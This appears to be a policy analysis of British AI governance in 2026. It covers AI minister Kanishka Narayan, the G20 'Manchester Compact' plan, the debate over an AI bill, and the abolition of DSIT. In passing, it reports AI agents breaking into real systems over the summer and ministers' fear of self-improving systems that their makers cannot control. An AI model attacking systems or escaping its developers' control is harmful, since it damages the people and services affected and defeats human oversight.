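Narayan and Burnham hope to secure international AI rules mainly through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Burnham told Labour's conference that he wanted a new global code on AI. By 30 November this had become the "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the G20 summit in November 2027. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain.

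Narayan told Ahmed that Britain had been testing models for three years and was better placed than any other country to do so. Burnham has offered the Institute's expertise to other governments, most of which could not quickly build their own. He has also told the United Nations that Britain could be an honest broker between competing national interests.

The United States is the main obstacle to an agreement, because the G20 works by consensus and most of the leading developers are American. Donald Trump has called talk of AI risks a hoax, and Ahmed notes reports that the White House warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Burnham seems to have planned for this, as he pointed out to MPs that "guardrails" was Trump's own word, which may make it easier to win US support.

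Even a successful compact would probably be a political agreement. Each country would still have to decide whether to put it into law, so the plan postpones the decision on a British bill.

### The case for binding rules now

People who want legislation sooner can make a strong case from ministers' own statements. Narayan thinks testing is insufficient and a major attack is close to inevitable. Burnham thinks the world is near a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. If they are right, waiting for a summit in November 2027 and then a bill is slow.

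Voluntary cooperation also lets companies decide what the government learns. Byrne raised this with Burnham, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would accept the four principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried too and thought governments needed to intervene. That is encouraging, but a company that wants intervention in general may still object to a particular inspection.

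Another gap is who is responsible for what AI agents do. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told Breese that only developers and deployers could have changed the outcome of the summer's attacks. An AI agent cannot pay a fine or go to prison. James Arnott, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, said that agents apparently could not be held liable in Britain for fraud, for example. A law could set out which company is responsible for an agent's actions without defining superintelligence.

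Narayan replies that Britain should build up its expertise and defences first, work through the G20, and legislate where there is a real need. This argument works best against Sobel's ban, which would have to define something that does not exist yet. It is much less convincing against a duty to report incidents, because ministers already want companies to report quickly and Britain could require this of companies that operate in the UK without waiting for anyone else.

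### The fear of losing investment

British investors have had little reason to campaign against an AI bill because there isn't one to oppose. The most forceful argument for lighter rules comes from Washington, where Trump says that controlling the pace of American laboratories would give China an advantage. The British argument would be more modest. Few leading models come from Britain, so a strict British law would do little to slow AI progress worldwide, but companies might release their products later in Britain or build their data centres elsewhere.

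Narayan has a lot to lose if that happens, because much of his policy depends on American companies continuing to spend. In February he claimed more than £68 billion of investment in AI infrastructure and research during his first months in the job. He does not seem to have answered the investment argument directly, but his remark about "doomerism" and his reluctance to introduce a bill suggest he gives it some weight.

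The argument has become weaker since the summer. Carrillo reports that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to "slow the pace" of gains in AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded warmly. These companies would find it hard to leave Britain over a law that required roughly what their leaders say they want. They might still object to a law that applied only in Britain, because it would add costs without slowing their competitors.

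A vague promise to legislate "wherever necessary" also leaves investors uncertain. Narayan told the founders in February that "markets punish uncertainty without hesitation". He was talking about the public finances, but the point applies equally to AI legislation. An investor deciding on a ten-year data centre project might prefer a moderate law now to the possibility of a severe one after a disaster.

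### Whether his views have moved

Part of the difference between February and October comes from the audience. Founders had come to hear about money and computing power, not cyber attacks. When MPs asked Narayan about the dangers of advanced AI in May, he could talk about the Institute and its testing. He also kept supporting growth after July. At the Labour conference he wanted more data centres, and in December he promoted contracts for British chips.

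In February, Narayan wanted machines to serve the people who used them, and in October he still wanted "machines that serve us". His concern in February was mostly that machines would make life uglier and work worse, but in October it included systems that their makers could not control.

His view of the risks does seem to have changed. He called testing insufficient and told companies to withhold unsafe systems. Both statements went further than what he had said in May, and a change of audience does not explain them. The most likely cause is that AI agents had broken into real systems over the summer. He was also serving under a new prime minister. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a Commons committee chair cited a Financial Times report of 2 July that the incoming prime minister's team was worried about "unfettered tech boosterism".

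On legislation, Narayan's answers to MPs are the fairest to compare because the audience is the same. In May he avoided saying whether there would be a bill, and in September he told Byrne that every option was open. The September answer is slightly more favourable to legislation, but companies can learn no more from it about what the law will require.

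## How the post compares with earlier AI and digital ministers

Britain has had a minister with AI in the job title since March 2023. The two people who held such a post before Narayan were at the lowest ministerial rank, and each combined AI with another subject. The technology secretaries above them were full members of the Cabinet, where they represented AI policy along with the rest of DSIT's work.

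### The ministers before him

Rishi Sunak's government formed DSIT from parts of the business and culture departments in February 2023 and appointed the first AI minister a month later. UK Parliament's list of the department's posts, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, gives the minister's title as Minister for AI and Intellectual Property.

| Minister | Dates | Rank | Department | Subjects |
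|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscount Camrose | March 2023 – July 2024 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State | DSIT | AI and intellectual property |
| Feryal Clark | July 2024 – September 2025 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State | DSIT | AI and digital government |
| Kanishka Narayan | September 2025 – July 2026 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State | DSIT | AI, online safety, semiconductors and intellectual property |
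| Michelle Donelan | February 2023 – July 2024 | Secretary of State | DSIT | The whole department, including AI |
| Chloe Smith | April – July 2023, during Donelan's maternity leave | Secretary of State | DSIT | The whole department, including AI |
| Peter Kyle | July 2024 – September 2025 | Secretary of State | DSIT | The whole department, which gained digital government in 2024 |
| Liz Kendall | September 2025 – July 2026 | Secretary of State | DSIT | The whole department, including AI |

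The AI minister's responsibilities have changed with each holder. An online reference entry, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, lists Clark's as the AI Safety Institute, AI transparency and ethics, AI regulation and AI opportunities. When Narayan took over, his official list kept the Institute and AI opportunities but did not mention regulation or ethics, and neither word appears in his current list of 14 items. "AI policy" may well cover both, and the entry on Clark is not an official source, but the change is consistent with the government's long hesitation over an AI bill.

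Digital ministers worked alongside the AI minister and, before 2023, had the field to themselves. These are the main ones since 2021:

| Minister | Dates | Rank | Department | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Philp | September 2021 – July 2022 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State | DCMS | Technology and the digital economy |
| Damian Collins | July – October 2022 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State | DCMS | Technology and the digital economy |
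| Paul Scully | October 2022 – November 2023 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State | DCMS, then DSIT | Technology and the digital economy |
| Julia Lopez | March 2023 – July 2024, with a break for maternity leave | Minister of State | DSIT | Data and digital infrastructure |
| Sir John Whittingdale | May – December 2023, covering for Lopez | Minister of State | DSIT | Data and digital infrastructure |
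| Saqib Bhatti | November 2023 – July 2024 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State | DSIT | Technology and the digital economy |
| Sir Chris Bryant | July 2024 – September 2025 | Minister of State | DSIT | Data protection and telecoms |
| Baroness Jones | July 2024 – September 2025 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State | DSIT | Future digital economy and online safety |
| Ian Murray | September 2025 – July 2026 | Minister of State | DSIT | Digital government and data |
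| Baroness Lloyd | September 2025 – July 2026 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State | DSIT and the business department | Digital economy, including cyber security, telecoms and space |

Throughout DSIT's existence, data and science each had a Minister of State, while AI had a Parliamentary Under-Secretary, a lower rank. Narayan's promotion gave AI the rank that data had held since 2023, and his invitation to attend Cabinet raised the post's standing further. Murray is still a Minister of State, at DCMS, but does not attend Cabinet.

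These jobs change hands quickly. Six people held the junior digital economy post in less than five years, and Collins lasted under four months. Camrose held the AI brief for 16 months and Clark for 14. Narayan is the first AI minister to keep the brief under a new prime minister, and if he still holds it in early January 2027, he will have had it longer than anyone else.

### What he is the first to do

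Press coverage used "first" in at least four senses.

The broadest claim is that he is Britain's first AI minister, as the University of Salford's *Expert comment* (2026) put it. This is false, because Camrose had AI in his title more than three years earlier. (The comment came from Richard Whittle, who really does hold the professorship that Akin Gump mistakenly gave to Narayan.)

Salford's headline called him the first *dedicated* AI minister, which is a better description. His title is the first to name only AI. His work is slightly wider, since *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* also lists robotics and semiconductors. Chips also go into cars, phones and power equipment, and not every robot uses AI. But no earlier minister spent as large a share of the job on AI.

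He is also the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. Neither Camrose nor Clark did, and nor did Narayan himself before July.

Donelan, Smith, Kyle and Kendall could all speak for AI in Cabinet before Narayan, and with more authority than he has. In *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet*, Koopman (2026) wrote that Burnham had given AI "its first dedicated seat", which is true only because of the word "dedicated". Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* overstated the post's rank by calling it AI's "highest seat in British government history". A Secretary of State ranks higher, and one was responsible for AI until the day Narayan was appointed.

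### AI ministers in other countries

Koopman also reported that Britain was the first country in Europe with a dedicated Cabinet-level minister for AI, but Akin Gump said Britain was following France and Canada, which already had senior AI posts.

| Country | First holder | Appointed | Rank | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Omar Sultan Al Olama | October 2017 | Minister of State, in the Cabinet | Since 2023 he has also run the Prime Minister's Office |
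| France | Clara Chappaz | September 2024 | Secretary of state, which is a junior rank in France | Higher education and research |
| Canada | Evan Solomon | May 2025 | Full member of the Cabinet | Innovation, Science and Economic Development |
| United Kingdom | Kanishka Narayan | July 2026 | Minister of State, attending Cabinet | Cabinet Office and BIST |

Both accounts can be right, because Chappaz was responsible for both AI and digital affairs. France had an AI minister first, but Britain was probably the first country in Europe to have a minister responsible only for AI.

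Solomon has the stronger position of the two English-speaking ministers. He is a full member of Canada's Cabinet, and his title, Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, combines two subjects that Burnham separated. The closest match to Narayan is Al Olama, who started with AI as his only subject and works close to the head of government. The Emirates added the digital economy and remote working to his title in 2020. Although this is only one case, it suggests that a government may find it hard to keep AI separate from the rest of digital policy for long.

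### The government's reasons and the industry's reaction

Burnham's government presented the end of DSIT as a way to put technology and innovation in the departments where they could have the most direct effect, not as a demotion. Its reason, according to the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026), was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of industry, culture and public services.

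Peers questioned this reasoning in their urgent question on 21 July. Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026) records that Lord Clement-Jones asked what the abolition would mean for the AI Safety Institute (the Security Institute's old name), the Sovereign AI fund, the Government Digital Service and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Baroness Anderson replied for the government that science and technology should not be "an isolated issue". She promised "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*, whose headline quotes one of the peers who heard her.

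Anderson gave one firm assurance, that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion budget. She also admitted, Computer Weekly reported, that ministers often say "AI" as shorthand for technology or science in general. This habit can make it easy for a government to treat a promotion for its AI minister as a promotion for all of technology. But the July changes gave quantum computing, space and telecoms no seat at Cabinet, and removed the Secretary of State who used to speak for them.

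The technology industry had lobbied against the change. In a joint letter, Julian David of the trade body techUK and Dom Hallas of Startup Coalition, which represents young companies, called it the "wrong change at the wrong time" (Times Higher Education, *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*). TechUK added that it would "send a terrible signal to the industry" (UKTN, *UK tech industry warns Burnham against scrapping DSIT*, 2026).

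Once Burnham had announced both decisions, many of the same people condemned one and praised the other:

- Matt Clifford, the former AI adviser, had said that abolishing DSIT "would be a big mistake". He called Narayan's appointment "fantastic".
- Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, thought it "really good news" that Narayan would attend Cabinet but expected science and AI to suffer in the business department.
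- Hallas told City AM that the abolition was "clearly a bad thing", and that if anyone could make up for it in Cabinet it would be Narayan.

The reaction was therefore less divided than it looked in the headlines. The industry liked the minister but disliked the reorganisation, so its praise for him is weak evidence that AI as a whole gained status.

Burnham may have given the industry a Cabinet seat partly to make up for the department it was losing. Dods Political Intelligence relays a Financial Times report in which an industry figure credited Narayan's promotion with helping to avert a wider "revolt". City AM also thought that calming the industry was part of the reason for it. The timing fits but isn't proof, as the lobbying came first and Narayan's appointment was announced late on Burnham's first night. Burnham's decision in November to chair a Cabinet committee on AI himself is better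 evidence than the promotion that he takes the subject seriously, because by then he no longer needed to win support for a reorganisation.

Some of the objections are also about what is convenient for the industry. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Tech Policy Press that people in tech policy would "need to speak with three times as many people" as before. That is inconvenient for lobbyists, but it does not by itself make policy worse. Coldicutt expected technology policy to become less prominent and thought this might not be a bad thing after years of breathless enthusiasm.

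### A Cabinet seat in place of a Secretary of State

Narayan called his invitation a sign of Burnham's "deep commitment to AI's importance". Mark Boost, who runs the cloud company Civo, said in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* that "direct access to cabinet decisions" showed that the government understood what AI meant for the economy. The Institute for Government also read the invitation as a sign that Burnham treats AI as a strategic priority, but noted that this was in tension with abolishing DSIT.

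This argument starts from Narayan's lack of access to Cabinet before July, but AI was already represented there through Kendall. Dods reported that Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, argued that the new AI minister could be less a "captain" than a "first mate" serving under a Secretary of State.

Skinner is right about AI but less so about Narayan, who also served under a Secretary of State at DSIT and so has not lost charge of a department. AI, however, has lost a Secretary of State separate from the business secretary. Suppose Cabinet had to choose between spending £200 million on computing for researchers and spending it on the steel industry. In 2025 Kyle could have argued for the computing as the business secretary's equal. Narayan would have to argue against Jonathan Reynolds, one of his two bosses, who is responsible for steel and controls both budgets. A junior minister who contradicts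 his own Secretary of State in front of the prime minister takes a risk, and most would settle the matter privately beforehand.

On the other hand, a technology secretary such as Kendall was also responsible for online safety, research, telecoms and digital government, whereas Narayan can focus on AI whenever he gets to speak. The technology secretary also had less influence than the rank implies. Even Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, who defends DSIT in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, accepts that at the start it "struggled to exercise clout across government".

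Rank matters most when ministers disagree about money or the law, and less when the prime minister already agrees with the AI minister. Times Higher Education's *Editor’s note* (2026) argued that ministers' influence and ability matter more than how departments are organised. That is reasonable in the short term, but a department usually lasts longer than a minister's good relations with a prime minister.

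### Closeness to the prime minister

The clearest gain for AI is having AI strategy, the Taskforce and the Security Institute close to the prime minister. This gain is smaller than it looks because Jade Leung, as Starmer's AI adviser, already reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, according to the *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Since July, the centre of government has gained a minister and a team of officials who can press other departments to act as well as give advice.

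The OPMC carries out a main recommendation that the Institute for Government's Commission on the Centre of Government made in 2024, as Markson reported, so the institute is not against a stronger centre. Dunlop objects to breaking up DSIT to supply part of the OPMC, and she doubts that moving AI to the centre will increase the public sector's use of it. Referring to the Government Digital Service, she writes, "After all, GDS struggled to implement digital transformation from the Cabinet Office."

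The Service's history is the best available test because its task of persuading departments to change how they use technology was much the same as the AI Taskforce's. Its results varied widely during its more than a decade in the Cabinet Office.

It began well under the 2010–15 coalition. According to the Institute for Government's *Making a success of digital government*, the Service brought government websites together into GOV.UK and sent people with digital skills into departments, while strict controls applied to large IT outsourcing contracts. The work caused a lot of conflict, and parts of the work failed. James Ball, writing for Tech Policy Press, attributes the early success to the "muscle" of the Cabinet Office, which let the Service strong-arm reluctant departments.

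The momentum then faded. The Institute for Government's later report, *Improving the management of digital government*, described progress as "painfully slow" and recommended a minister responsible for digital government. In 2019 the Commons Science and Technology Committee traced the decline to 2015, when Francis Maude stopped being Cabinet Office minister. UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake up in digital government* reports that the committee found political leadership lacking and thought the Service did not have enough authority to bring about change.

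The Service was in the Cabinet Office in both periods, so its place at the centre cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that it had a determined minister and control over contracts in the first period, and less of both in the second. Dunlop's example shows that a place at the centre is not enough, though it may still help.

Narayan knows the subject and cares about it, as Maude did, but the government does not appear to have given the Taskforce any power to block another department's spending. Without that power, a department that prefers its old software can keep it against Narayan's advice.

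### Reach across departments, but no department of his own

Supporters of the new structure argue that an AI minister with posts in two departments can do things a technology secretary could not. Boost expected Narayan to have "real leverage to break down cross-Whitehall silos". Greg Clark, a former Conservative business secretary and former chair of the Commons science committee, thought the reorganisation could improve coordination, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham's First Cabinet*. Dame Chi Onwurah, whose committee used to oversee DSIT, told Markson that embedding technology across government had merit as a "big picture idea".

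The strongest practical point in its favour, noted by Dods, is that the business department, BIST, can link UKRI and Innovate UK, which fund research and new products, with the British Business Bank, which helps companies to raise money. A university team with a new chip design could in principle get a research grant, a loan and a first government contract through a single department. Reynolds made a similar argument on BBC radio, saying that science would be "at the forefront" of his department and that British inventions would reach the market more easily.

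Johnson expected the opposite, telling City AM that science, AI and innovation would have to compete there with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy, and were "just not going to get a look-in". There is some historical support for his view. Edward Heath created a large Department of Trade and Industry in 1970, and later governments broke up such departments because they were hard to run and big industries crowded out small ones, according to Institute for Government research cited by Raconteur.

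His prediction has not come true for AI so far. The October package and Budget provided several hundred million pounds for AI, and BIST signed chip contracts in December. The prediction may still come true for less fashionable technologies, which have no minister at Cabinet and which the prime minister does not make speeches about.

Like Camrose and Clark, Narayan has no budget of his own. But a technology secretary who wanted to move money from a research programme to AI could do much of it within one department, while Narayan now has to persuade Reynolds, Haigh or both. Dods concludes that his strength will depend on the money, officials and authority that come with the Taskforce.

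His narrower range of subjects is a more straightforward advantage, and it addresses the complaints about his old remit that Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty reported. His list has grown from six items to 14, but most involve the same companies and the same few questions about computing, skills and risk.

### AI without digital government

Dunlop's main criticism is that Burnham separated AI from the digital work it depends on. She argues that DSIT could consider AI "in the round", together with other new technologies, infrastructure and the government's digital strategy.

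Part of this criticism is overstated, because BIST still covers AI alongside most other new technologies. But the criticism about digital government is hard to rebut.

Starmer's ministers had brought the two together only eighteen months before Burnham separated them. In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) described a new "digital centre of Government" inside DSIT. It combined the Service with the office that set digital and data standards for departments, the government's AI incubator, the Geospatial Commission and part of a unit for responsible technology. The same organisation could then write the standards for a department's data and build AI tools that used the data.

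DSIT may not have been the right home for this work, though. In June 2026, a month before the reshuffle, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre, because every department now depends on digital systems. The passage appears in Trendall (2026), *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. Burnham followed that reasoning for AI but sent the Service to DCMS. DCMS has traditionally been a small department with little political weight, which makes it an odd base for a team that has to tell larger departments what to do.

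A think-tank report called *The Smart State* recommended putting the Service in DCMS some years ago, when the Cabinet Office ran some digital programmes and DCMS ran others. According to ITPro's *Give DCMS responsibility for GDS, urges think tank*, the report warned that this split "diffuses accountability" and slows things down, and recommended bringing everything together in one place. Burnham put the Service in DCMS but recreated the split, with AI adoption in the Cabinet Office and the engineers in DCMS.

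It is unclear why he did so. People familiar with the discussions told City AM that the idea of breaking up DSIT came from inside the Cabinet Office. Johnson said that officials there had resented losing a central function in 2024. No 10 and DSIT refused to comment. Resentment could explain why the Cabinet Office wanted AI, but it does not explain why the Digital Service went to DCMS, since officials who wanted it back would hardly have sent it there.

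### The cost of reorganising

Even a well-designed change takes time and money. Raconteur quotes an Institute for Government estimate that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up, and Dunlop writes that a restructuring can cost hundreds of millions in total once pay, IT systems and lost work are included. The direct costs of Burnham's changes may be towards the lower end, since the OPMC is the only new organisation of the three.

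Lost time is the more serious problem for AI policy. Raconteur mentions industry estimates of about six months. Kendall had warned in January 2026 that Britain had two years to secure a foothold in AI, so six months would be a quarter of that time. Both figures are rough, because Kendall's was a political warning and the industry estimates came from people who opposed the change.

Ian Hogarth, the chair of the AI Security Institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The Institute relies on technical staff who could earn far more elsewhere. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October, "while everyone shuffles the deckchairs". Ministers were indeed still deciding in September where some teams would go.

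The Digital Service has now moved twice in two years, and the first move, to DSIT in July 2024, is the best guide to the likely effects of the second. *Rewiring the state* found that the delays caused by the first move, together with changing priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's plans for digital services. That was a smaller change than Burnham's, and its effects were still visible nearly two years later.

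Continuity among ministers has reduced the effect this time. Nearly all of BIST's ministers came from DSIT or the old business department, according to the Institute for Government, and Narayan did not need the months a newcomer would have spent learning the subject. His officials had much more to adjust to, including new colleagues, new managers and in some cases new computer systems.

DSIT's record also weakens the case for keeping it. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed its problems as low morale, "perpetual restructuring", doubts about its leadership and slow progress in important areas. He also thought it had been too taken with American technology companies and AI hype. Some of these problems were reasons to change the department, but the constant restructuring was a reason to leave it alone for a while. Dunlop argues that Burnham could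 have given DSIT more backing instead.

The committee of MPs that examined the 2024 transfer thought the Digital Service belonged in the Cabinet Office but did not recommend moving it back, which it considered unrealistic so late in the parliament. Dunlop calls the end of DSIT a mistake but does not recommend reversing it either, accepting that "it is done now" and asking Burnham to make clear who is responsible for what.
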